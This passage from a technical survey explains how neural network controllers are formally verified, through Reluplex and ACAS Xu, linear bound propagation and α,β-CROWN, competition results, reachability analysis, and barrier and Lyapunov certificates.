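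1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, 3.10 ≤ ψ ≤ π, 980 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200, 960 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200,

and the condition on the scores is

y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right).

A counterexample would be an input in the box for which y_clear is less than or equal to each of the other four scores.

### Reluplex

To check these properties, Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex, which extends the simplex method for linear programs. It treats a ReLU's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then repairs these violations one at a time and splits a neuron into its two cases only if the repairs keep failing.

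As an example, they ask whether the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) can output a value between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero and proceeds as follows.

1. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises y to 0.5.
2. The sum no longer adds up, so it raises the output of the first ReLU to 0.5.
3. That ReLU now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, so it raises the input to 0.5.
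4. This makes x = 0.5 and gives the second ReLU an input of −0.5. The output of that ReLU is already 0, as it should be.

Every condition now holds, and Reluplex has found a solution without considering any cases separately.

On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex split a neuron only after five attempts to repair it. Throughout the search, it also narrowed the range of values each neuron could take. Splitting about 10 percent of the neurons was often enough to determine the cases of all the others. The run times were still long, and the table gives the average per network for the properties that Reluplex settled.

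| Property | Networks | Result | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for clear of conflict stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 2.7 hours |
| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 38 minutes |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not clear of conflict | 42 | Proved | 11 minutes |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying away: not clear of conflict | 42 | Proved | 5 minutes |
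| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
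| 10. Distant intruder: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 6 hours |

The two properties failed for different reasons. The engineers decided that the violations of property 2 were acceptable because the networks strongly favor repeating the previous advisory, so the fault was in the property. The counterexample to property 8 was a real error in which the network disagreed with the lookup table, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining.

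The size of the box greatly affects how long a proof takes. Katz and colleagues also checked whether small changes to an input could change the advisory. For one input, proving that the advisory stays the same took 6 seconds when each input value could change by up to 0.01, and 4 hours when it could change by up to 0.1.

### Bounding the output

Most of the leading tools now begin by calculating limits that the output cannot exceed, which takes much less computation than checking separate cases. If even the worst value within those limits meets the condition, the property holds and the separate checks are unnecessary.

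The simplest version is interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer. If x lies between −1 and 1 in the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] for y. The true range is [0, 1], because y is the absolute value of x. The computed interval is too wide because interval arithmetic adds the two maxima, even though the first ReLU reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1.

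Linear bound propagation avoids this by keeping track of how each neuron depends on x. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between ℓ and u. If ℓ ≥ 0, the neuron is always active and ReLU(z) = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive and ReLU(z) = 0. If ℓ is negative and u positive, two straight lines enclose the function:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the curve's endpoints at z = ℓ and z = u. The lower line passes through the origin with a slope α that the verifier may choose.

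In the example, both neurons have ℓ = −1 and u = 1. The upper lines give ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding them cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. With α = 0, the lower lines give y ≥ 0. The linear bounds are therefore [0, 1], which is exact here. A verifier could prove y ≤ 1.5 with linear bounds but not with intervals.

For a deeper network, the calculation runs backward from the output. To find a lower bound, the verifier follows these steps:

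1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the ReLUs in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each ReLU that has a positive weight by its lower line, and each one that has a negative weight by its upper line.
3. Express the result in terms of the previous layer's outputs and collect the terms.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, which gives a bound of the form y ≥ a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b.
5. Find the smallest value of this formula in the box, using the low end of the range for each input with a positive coefficient and the high end for each input with a negative one.

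The lines depend on ℓ and u, so the verifier needs a range for every hidden neuron. It can find each range by running the same procedure on the part of the network that leads to that neuron. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, one backward run takes about as long as computing the gradient in an ordinary training step. The method also works for multiplication, sines and other functions that straight lines can enclose. Engineers can therefore bound formulas that combine the controller with the plant's equations, including the conditions in safety certificates.

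### Choosing better slopes

The bound can still be too loose to prove a true property. Adding −0.5x to the example gives y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5x, which is 0.5x for positive x and −1.5x for negative x, so its minimum is 0. If both lower lines have slope 0, the verifier's lower bound on y is −0.5x, which is −0.5 at x = 1. The verifier then can't prove that y stays above −0.1, even though y does.

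With slopes α₁ and α₂ for the two neurons, the lower bound becomes

y ≥ (α₁ − α₂ − 0.5)x.

Setting α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = 0 makes the right-hand side zero for every x, which is the exact minimum. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so a verifier can search this range for a better one. The verifier α,β-CROWN does this by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights, and it can stop at any time with a bound that still holds.

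### Splitting the box

The other way to tighten a bound is to divide the problem. If the verifier splits the range of x at 0, neither neuron switches between active and inactive within either half. From 0 to 1, the first neuron is active, the second is inactive and y = 0.5x. From −1 to 0, the first is inactive, the second is active and y = −1.5x. The lower bound is 0 on both halves, even with the original slopes.

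Branch-and-bound repeats this step. The verifier keeps a list of unsettled boxes. It computes a bound for each box, removes those where the bound proves the property, and cuts each remaining box in two. Smaller boxes have tighter bounds, because more neurons stay in one case and the straight lines lie closer to the other neurons' curves. α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

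A poor choice of cut can waste most of this effort. One rule is to cut the longest side of the box. A rule that often works better is to multiply the length of each side by the absolute value of that input's coefficient in the linear bound, then cut the side with the largest product. If the bound is 2x₁ + 0.1x₂ and the sides for x₁ and x₂ have lengths 1 and 10, the products are 2 and 1, so the verifier cuts x₁ even though its side is shorter.

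Smaller boxes also help with conditions that the network can meet in several ways. Property 3 holds if at least one turn has a lower score than clear of conflict at every point in the box. The turn can differ between points, so the verifier might prove that strong left has a lower score in one part of the box and strong right in another.

Cutting the input box works well for ACAS Xu, where cutting every side once gives only 32 boxes. An image network can have more than 100,000 inputs, and cutting each of them once is impossible. For such networks, verifiers usually split neurons instead, as Reluplex does. The verifier creates one branch where a neuron is active and another where it is inactive, and uses that constraint when it computes the bound for each branch.

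In practice, α,β-CROWN combines these methods in three stages:

1. **Attack.** The program moves many points through the box toward a violation, as in the training method of Flinkow and colleagues. If it finds a counterexample, it stops.
2. **Quick bound.** If the attack fails, it computes linear bounds for the whole box. These may already prove the property.
3. **Full search.** If they do not, it starts branch-and-bound and continues to look for counterexamples in the smaller boxes. If time runs out, the answer is "unknown".

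SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool, uses only an attack and quick bounds, so its results give an idea of how much each stage contributes. In the 2026 verification competition, it reported 1,007 violations, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Most of the counterexamples were therefore easy to find, but most of the proofs needed more than a quick bound.

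### What the tools can now verify

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how 13 tools performed on the same problems. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer and got nothing for "unknown". The organizers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each of the 24 main benchmarks scored 100.

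| Tool | Score (of 2,400) | All instances settled (of 3,373) | ACAS Xu (of 186) | VGG-16 (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 3,164 | 186 | 18 |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 3,108 | 186 | 16 |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 2,679 | 186 | 15 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 2,637 | 183 | 15 |

α,β-CROWN had also won the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, with NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. Vibecheck was new in 2026. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it finished within 3 percent of the winner.

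The ACAS Xu benchmark uses the ten properties from 2017 and tests the first four on all 45 networks. Three tools settled all 186 instances within the time limit of 116 seconds per instance, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. These included property 7 and the four cases of property 1 on which Reluplex had timed out. α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many instances. Part of the improvement comes from faster hardware, since the leading tools ran on graphics processors, but these networks are no longer a serious test for the best verifiers.

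The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Its 18 properties state that the classification stays the same when an image's input values change, with the number of changed values ranging from one to all 150,528. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, with an average time limit of 20 minutes.

A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify, however. α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of 200 instances for two vision transformers (another type of image network), each with fewer than 80,000 parameters. ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200, but the organizers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of image classifiers trained to resist small changes to their inputs, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 instances. The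 designers of both benchmarks selected for difficulty, so these success rates do not apply to typical networks.

For controllers with a handful of inputs and a few hundred neurons, an engineer can now check many properties in minutes and check them again after each round of retraining.

### From correct outputs to safe flight

Teuber and colleagues' objection to proofs about the network alone applies here too, because whether the aircraft collide also depends on how they move and on every later advisory.

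In the box for property 3, for example, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and are at most 1,800 feet apart, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet. A near mid-air collision means that the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. If they are already at the same altitude, every state in the box is in the losing set for a system that can only turn left or right. The proof shows that the network advises a turn, but in these states the turn is too late to prevent a near mid-air collision.

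Property 3 also doesn't specify which way the aircraft turns. If the networks alternated between strong left and strong right advisories every second, each advisory would satisfy the property, but the aircraft would weave along its original course toward the intruder.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined the ACAS Xu networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows each advisory exactly and immediately. Even under these favorable conditions, they found encounters that began with the aircraft more than 60,000 feet apart and ended in a near mid-air collision.

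## Computing where the controlled system can go

Bak and Tran needed only one collision to show that the ACAS Xu networks are unsafe, but a proof that a controller is safe has to cover every starting state and every action that follows. Reachability analysis does this by computing with sets of states. The reachable set contains every state that the closed loop can enter from a given set of starting states. Verifiers compute an over-approximation of it. If that larger set never touches the unsafe set, the system is safe for the length of time that the computation covers.

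### One control period at a time

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, describe the loop that most tools use:

1. Enclose the current states in a set. At first, this is the starting set.
2. Bound the network's actions over that set, for example by bound propagation.
3. Push the states and actions through the plant's equations of motion for one control period. This gives one set for everything that happens during the period and another for the states at its end.
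4. Start again from the set at the end of the period, and repeat until the time limit.

Suppose the gap to the car ahead is between 41 and 45 m, the closing speed is between 19 and 20 m/s, and the verifier finds that the network will brake at 4 to 5 m/s². After a control period of 0.1 s, the closing speed is between 18.5 and 19.6 m/s and the gap is between 39.02 and 43.13 m. The next round starts from these ranges, and a proof that covers 5 s takes 50 rounds.

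The third step must account for the motion between readings, while the action stays fixed. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, treat the action as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero:

x' = f(x, u), u' = 0.

An existing tool for nonlinear equations can then handle the whole control period, starting from a set of combined states and actions.

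### How the computed set outgrows the real one

In the example, both ranges widened in a single round. Over many rounds, this growth can make a proof fail even when the real system is settling.

Suppose a car should follow another at 40 m, and let e be the actual gap minus 40 m. Once a second, the controller sets the rate u at which the gap changes, so e_{k+1} = e_k + u_k. It uses u = −0.5e, which halves e every second. If e starts between −4 and 4 m, it is between −2 and 2 m after one second and between −1 and 1 m after two.

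A verifier that keeps separate ranges for state and action instead computes a range that grows each round. For e in [−4, 4], the action is in [−2, 2], and adding the two ranges gives [−6, 6]. This includes the case e = 4 and u = 2, in which the car is too far behind and drops back further. The controller never does that, but the separate ranges don't record which action goes with which state. In the second round, the action is in [−3, 3] and e is in [−9, 9]. After six rounds, the computed range is about ±46 m, which includes a collision, while the real gap is within about 6 cm of 40 m.

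The remedy is to keep track of how the action depends on the state. The verifier can write the starting states as e = 4α, where α is any number from −1 to 1. The action is then −2α, and the sum is exactly 4α − 2α = 2α.

For a real network, the verifier also has to allow for the error in its bounds. Suppose the bounds show only that u is within 0.1 of −0.5e. How fast the set grows then depends on how the verifier stores these errors. If it stores them as plain intervals, it no longer tracks how later actions depend on them, and they grow by half each round. If it gives each error its own variable, it can account for the controller's corrections, which shrink old errors along with everything else.

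| Method | After 1 s | 2 s | 6 s | 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real range of e, in metres | ±2 | ±1 | ±0.06 | ±0.004 |
| Separate ranges for state and action | ±6 | ±9 | ±46 | ±231 |
| Link kept, errors stored as intervals | ±2.1 | ±1.25 | ±2.1 | ±11 |
| Link kept, errors stored as variables | ±2.1 | ±1.15 | ±0.26 | ±0.20 |

A related problem appears when the state has several variables and the verifier draws an upright box around the possible states after each round. If the motion turns a square of side 2 by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has side 2.83. The next round turns that whole box by another 45 degrees, and the new box around it has side 4, although the true set of states is still a square of side 2. After a full circle, the box is 16 times as wide as the original square. Specialists call this growth the wrapping effect.

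### Three ways to keep the link

A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval for the remaining error. For example, Wang and colleagues approximate the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^{−x}), a common alternative to ReLU, by 0.5 + 0.25x − 0.02083x³ with an error of less than 0.0002. Because the polynomial still contains the starting state, terms can cancel as they did in the car example, but the error interval cannot cancel and so grows as in the third row of the table. They reduce this growth by carrying the errors from one network layer to the next as symbols and converting them to intervals as late as possible.

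In a polynomial zonotope, the errors have their own variables from the start. An ordinary zonotope is a center plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. In two dimensions it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of the factors, so it can be curved. For example, the points (α, α²) form an arc, while any convex set containing them must also include the area between the arc and the line joining its ends. Kochdumper and colleagues use the same factors for the states and actions, which preserves the link between them when the two are combined.

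The linear bounds from network verification also keep the link between state and action, because they bound each action by linear functions of the state. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between linear bounds for the controller and Taylor models for the motion that follows.

On a six-state cruise-control problem, Kochdumper and colleagues report a computation time of 2 s for polynomial zonotopes, against 312 s and 1,512 s for two tools based on Taylor models. They took the other tools' times from earlier papers, so part of the difference may come from different computers. Wang and colleagues found that their own Taylor-model tool gave the tightest sets in a comparison of seven tools. A competition in which each team tunes its own tool and all the tools run on one server gives a better comparison.

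### Splitting the starting set

If the computed set is still too large, the verifier can split the starting set into pieces and analyze each one separately. Smaller pieces produce smaller errors, and the verifier can analyze many of them in parallel. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of uncertain state variables. Splitting each variable's range into four gives 16 pieces for two variables, 4,096 for six and almost 17 million for twelve.

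It therefore matters where the starting set is divided. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) keeps the set's variables throughout the loop and uses them to decide how to divide it. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) adds a backward computation, which starts from a target set and finds the states that lead to it.

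Another option is to bound several rounds as one formula, which avoids putting a box around the states in between. The formula contains a copy of the network for every round, so it soon needs a lot of computation. *Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, 2025) limits the number of rounds in each formula and refines the sets only where the safety constraint requires it. For a system with two state variables, this took 3 s, compared with 21 s for splitting and 29 s for a single formula over the whole period. For a ground robot with three state variables, it took 9 s and splitting took 540 s. For a quadrotor with six state variables, only Rober's method succeeded, in 32 s.

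### What the tools proved in 2026

Sasaki and colleagues report how four tools performed on the 12 problems of the 2026 competition. No controller had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. These networks are much smaller than the largest standalone image classifier that α,β-CROWN verified. In a closed loop, the error from each pass through the network feeds into the next.

The table shows selected results. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds with Taylor models, and JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes. The table omits the fourth tool, immrax, because it assumes the controller reacts continuously, an assumption that changed the verdict on a pendulum problem.

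| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Smaller starting set only, 10 s |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | No result reported | Smaller starting set only, 7 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | Unknown | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 825 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved |
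| Navigation, set-trained controller | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 8 s |

The quadrotor has 12 state variables. Its position and velocity in each of three directions can start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and it must climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 s. CORA proved this without splitting the starting set as heavily as CROWN-Reach, which cut it into 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only when each of the six ranges was 100 times narrower (±0.004), so its proof covers a trillionth of the original starting set by volume.

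In the docking problem, a spacecraft approaches another and must keep its speed within 0.2 + 0.002054d metres per second, where d is the distance between them in metres, so the limit falls as it gets closer. No tool proved that the spacecraft obeys this limit for the full starting set. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its computed set of reachable states "explodes over time". JuliaReach found a proof after halving the range of starting velocities in both directions, which leaves a quarter of the original set.

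Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. The starting set also comes very close to that limit. At its closest corner, the spacecraft is 99 m away and can be moving at 0.396 m/s, where the limit is 0.403 m/s, so a slight over-approximation would cross it. Halving the velocity range lowers the highest starting speed to 0.198 m/s.

"Unknown" means that the tool found neither a proof nor a counterexample, so the controller may still be safe. For example, CORA could not decide whether one of the two double-pendulum controllers was safe, but CROWN-Reach proved that it was after splitting the starting set into 225 pieces. CORA looks for violations in random simulations. Before reporting one, it repeats the failing run with reachability analysis, because rounding and other numerical errors could make an ordinary simulation wrong.

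Frequent control steps also make the problem harder. In the cart-pole problem, a cart balances a pole and the controller acts every 0.02 s for 10 s, which means 500 passes through the network. CORA proved that the pole settles, but only after each side of the starting set was shrunk to 40 percent of its original length. With four state variables, that leaves less than 3 percent of the original volume.

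Progress over the past year was mostly in speed. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous competition, in which five tools were tested on the same 12 problems. The verdicts of the four returning tools hardly changed in 2026, but JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### VerticalCAS

VerticalCAS is related to ACAS Xu but tells a pilot to climb or descend rather than turn. It has nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory. In the competition's problem, the aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and is descending toward it. The two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten one-second steps.

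For most advisories, the pilot may choose among three accelerations. Covering every choice over ten seconds could mean checking 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, so the teams fixed the choice in advance. In one version the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, and in the other always the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach reached the same verdicts:

| Initial descent | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
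|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |

At 22.5 ft/s, the result depends entirely on how hard the pilot pulls up. Even the proof for the worst acceleration does not cover every pilot, because a different acceleration leads to a different state and perhaps a different advisory.

At an initial descent rate of 28.5 ft/s, no network could have met this specification. The strongest acceleration that the rules allow is a third of gravity, or 10.7 ft/s². Even if the pilot applies it at once, the aircraft descends 2 · 28.5 − ½ · 10.7 · 2² ≈ 35.5 feet in two seconds, but it has at most 33 feet to spare. The whole starting set is therefore in the losing set. At 25.5 ft/s, the same maneuver takes the aircraft down 29.5 feet, so only the closest starting positions are in the losing set.

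None of these violations is a near mid-air collision yet, because the aircraft lose their horizontal separation only after 25 s, and the specification limits their vertical distance during the first 10 s.

### Training controllers for smaller sets

Some controllers are much easier to verify than others that do the same job. In the competition's navigation problem, a robot starts near (3, 3) and has to reach a goal around (0, 0) after 6 s, with a square obstacle in the way. The problem includes two networks of the same size, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other with set-based training. CORA needed 412 s and repeated splitting to verify the ordinary network, but only 2.3 s for the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach cut the starting set into 640 pieces for the ordinary network and 25 for the set-trained one.

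Set-based training exposes the network to small sets of states instead of single states. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, developed the method for image classifiers. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to controllers. For each state s, the training program takes all states within a distance ε of it in every variable. It encloses the actions that the network could take there in a zonotope, then adjusts the weights to increase

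Q(s, c) − (η/ε) · Σ ln dᵢ.

Here c is the center of the action set and Q is a second network's estimate of future reward. The number dᵢ is the width of the set for the i-th action, and η sets how strongly the program penalizes width. The first term favors actions with high estimated reward, and the second favors similar actions in similar states.

Smaller sets help the verifier because the actual actions vary less and the approximation of each neuron gets tighter. The upper line used in linear bounds is 0.5 too high at zero when a ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1, but only 0.05 too high when the input ranges from −0.1 to 0.1.

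Wendl and colleagues could verify set-trained controllers for input errors up to nine times as large as they could for controllers trained by other methods. Those methods included training on the worst individual inputs a search could find. Networks trained this way resisted the kind of search used in their training, but their guaranteed performance was no better than after ordinary training.

The same research group develops CORA, the set-based training method and the navigation problem, so the comparison could favor its own tools. But the benefit of set-based training is not specific to CORA's polynomial zonotopes, since CROWN-Reach was also much faster on the set-trained network and JuliaReach could verify only that network.

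Set-based training took a little under twice as long as ordinary training on the navigation task. It can also make a controller more conservative, as when one set-trained drone reached its target altitude more slowly. Set-based training doesn't guarantee safety by itself, so the trained network still needs a safety proof.

The proof for the ordinary navigation network also applies only when the robot knows its state exactly, which the competition assumes. When Wendl and colleagues added small errors to the inputs of a controller with ordinary training, some of its paths hit the obstacle.

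### Beyond the time limit

The cruise-control proof covers only the first 5 s. The lead car is still braking then and has slowed from about 32 m/s to about 23 m/s, so the following car is in a situation that the starting set did not include.

A finite computation can sometimes bound where the system can go for unlimited time. Suppose the computed set of states at the end of some control period lies entirely inside the starting set, and the equations of motion do not change with time. Then all later motion stays within the sets already computed, because the computation covered every state in the starting set.

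For the car following at 40 m, a verifier that keeps the link between state and action finds that e is within ±2.1 after one second. This is inside the starting range of ±4, so e never leaves that range again. For the same controller, a less precise verifier that uses separate ranges for state and action gets ±6, which is too wide to conclude anything about later times.

When the sets do not close in this way, a verifier can search directly for an invariant set. Wang and colleagues write that this is still hard for systems with many variables and general nonlinear dynamics. Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, avoid the time limit by dividing the whole state space into cells. For each cell, they compute where one step could lead under different groups of controllers and exclude the groups that could lead to an obstacle.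 Training then keeps the network within the permitted groups, which guarantees safety at every time step. The drawback is again the number of pieces. With ten divisions per variable, a system with two state variables has 100 cells, and one with 12, like the quadrotor, has a trillion.

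## Certificates that prove a controller safe or stable

A certificate is a single function that assigns a number to every state. It replaces Sun and Shoukry's cells and, like them, can give a guarantee without a time limit. An engineer proves that, from every state in a region, this number changes in the required way over one control period. The same argument applies to every later period, so the proof doesn't require following a trajectory.

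### Barrier functions

A barrier function h certifies safety. It is negative on every unsafe state, and wherever h(state) ≥ 0 it satisfies

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(state), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the system starts at x₀ with h(x₀) ≥ 0. Then h(x₁) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x₀) ≥ 0, because 1 − γ is not negative. The same argument from x₁ gives h(x₂) ≥ 0, and likewise for every later state. The states with h ≥ 0 therefore form an invariant set, and since h is negative on every unsafe state, the system never reaches one.

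For the braking car, the margin p − v²/(2·5) is such a function while the gap is closing, because full braking keeps it constant. After full braking for a time t, the gap is p − vt + 2.5t² and the closing speed is v − 5t, so

h = p − vt + 2.5t² − (v − 5t)²/10 = p − v²/10.

If the gap is opening, the car needs no braking distance and h equals p. At p = 0 with no closing speed, h is zero rather than negative, so the car should start with h above zero. If γ is below 1, h then stays above zero.

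γ sets how fast the car may use up its margin, and a smaller γ makes it brake earlier and more gently. At 20 m/s, coasting for one period lowers h by 2 m. With γ = 1, the car may coast as long as h stays at or above zero, so it can coast down to a gap of 42 m, the same limit as in the one-step check against the losing set. With γ = 0.1, h may fall by at most a tenth per period, so the car must stop coasting at 60 m, and at 45 m it must brake at about 3.7 m/s² or harder.

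The condition compares only the states at two readings, but for this car it also covers the time between them. With a fixed deceleration a of at most 5 m/s², h changes at the rate −v(1 − a/5). This rate is never positive while the gap is closing, so h is lowest at the second reading. For a controller that reacts continuously, the condition becomes h′ ≥ −αh, where h′ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant.

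### Lyapunov functions

A car can stay safe forever without ever settling at the distance it should keep. A Lyapunov function V proves that a system converges to an equilibrium, a state in which it stays once there. V is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and at each step

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(state), with 0 < κ ≤ 1.

After k steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵏ V(x₀), which shrinks toward zero. If V is continuous and the region is closed and bounded, then for any small distance r, V has a smallest value m > 0 among the states at least r away from the equilibrium. Once (1 − κ)ᵏ V(x₀) drops below m, the state must be within r of the equilibrium, and it stays there. This holds for every r, so the system converges to the equilibrium.

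If a car should follow at 40 m and halves its distance error e every second, then V = e² falls to (0.5e)² = 0.25V each second. This proves that the error converges to zero from every starting value, with no limit on the time covered.

Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, show how a safety guarantee differs from a stability guarantee. Their simulated car moves at constant speed along a straight path, starts within 1 unit of it and must stay within 5 units. The first controller they verified was safe, but the car settled far from the path. Requiring a larger safety margin reduced the error, but it stayed above 0.5. The car came close to the path only after the researchers added terms that rewarded stability to the training loss.

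### Learning a controller and its certificate together

For two cars on a straight road, the certificate can be derived with algebra. When the controller is a neural network, researchers usually have no formula to start from, so they train a second network to serve as the certificate. They usually train both networks together so that each can adapt to the other.

Zhao and colleagues used a controller with 5 hidden neurons and a barrier function with 10. They sampled a grid of states and trained both networks until no sampled state violated the barrier conditions. A solver then checked the conditions over the whole region. The first controller and barrier function for the car failed this check even though their training loss was zero, so the researchers retrained them with a larger margin.

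Later methods feed such failures back into training, an approach known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, describe a full version:

1. Propose a controller and a Lyapunov function. From each network, subtract its own output at the equilibrium, so that both are exactly zero there. Train V briefly to resemble a simple bowl, such as three times the squared distance from the equilibrium.
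2. Search for states that violate the conditions by moving many points toward larger violations.
3. Add these states to the training data, retrain both networks and search again. Repeat until the search finds nothing.
4. Run a verifier over the whole region. If it returns a small box that may contain a violation, sample states around that box, add the violations to the data and go back to training.

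Only the last step can give a proof. The earlier searches take little compute and keep the verifier from running for hours on a candidate with obvious faults.

### Restricting the check to a level set

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN work on boxes, but the system can leave a box even if V decreases throughout it. Suppose the box is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, −1 ≤ y ≤ 1 and V = x² + 4y². A step from (0.9, 0.9) to (1.5, 0) lowers V from 4.05 to 2.25 but takes the system outside the box, into a region the verifier has not checked.

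The remedy is to guarantee convergence only from a level set, the states in the box with V below some threshold ρ. With ρ = 1, this set is an ellipse that fits inside the box. A state in the ellipse has V < 1, so the next state also has V < 1 and lies in the ellipse. In general, the verifier must prove that every state in the box meets at least one of two conditions:

- V(state) ≥ ρ, so the guarantee does not cover this state; or
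- V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(state), and the next state is in the box.

According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, requiring a decrease over the whole box is likely to fail even when a valid certificate exists. For example, a pendulum with a weak motor may be impossible to control near the corners of the box.

The restriction also means that training can satisfy the condition by making V exceed ρ almost everywhere. The level set is then nearly empty, so the condition covers almost no useful states. Training therefore needs a term that rewards a large level set.

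### The difficulty near the equilibrium

At the equilibrium, V is zero both before and after the step, so the condition holds with no margin. Near the equilibrium, V decreases so little that a verifier that over-approximates even slightly cannot rule out an increase. Using smaller boxes does not solve this for the box that contains the equilibrium. Rounding can also affect the result there. Ladner and colleagues note that whether a point very close to the boundary of a property counts as a counterexample can depend on the details of floating-point arithmetic.

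Some verifiers allow a tiny tolerance. Others exclude a small neighborhood of the equilibrium and prove only that the system enters it and stays there, which is often sufficient in practice. Hu and colleagues prove convergence to the equilibrium itself by analyzing the neighborhood separately, using the fact that a smooth system is almost linear close to its equilibrium.

In one dimension, suppose z′ = −az + g(z), where a is positive and the nonlinear part g is at most Hz²/2 in size. With V = z²,

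V′ = 2z · z′ ≤ −2az² + H|z|³ = −(2a − H|z|)z².

V therefore decreases wherever 0 < |z| < 2a/H. If the neighborhood the verifier leaves out fits inside this range, the two proofs leave no gap between them. With several state variables, the permitted neighborhood is smaller because it also depends on the shape of V. In one example, the researchers left out a ball of radius 0.04 and could have left out one with a radius of up to 0.0617.

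However, they estimate H, the bound on the curvature, by taking the largest value found at many sampled states. A larger value between samples would invalidate the local proof, so it still needs a guaranteed bound.

### Training on the verifier's bounds

Training on counterexamples removes violations at individual states, but the verifier's bounds can remain loose. The best earlier method of this kind needed 8.9 hours to verify a controller for a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves only in a vertical plane.

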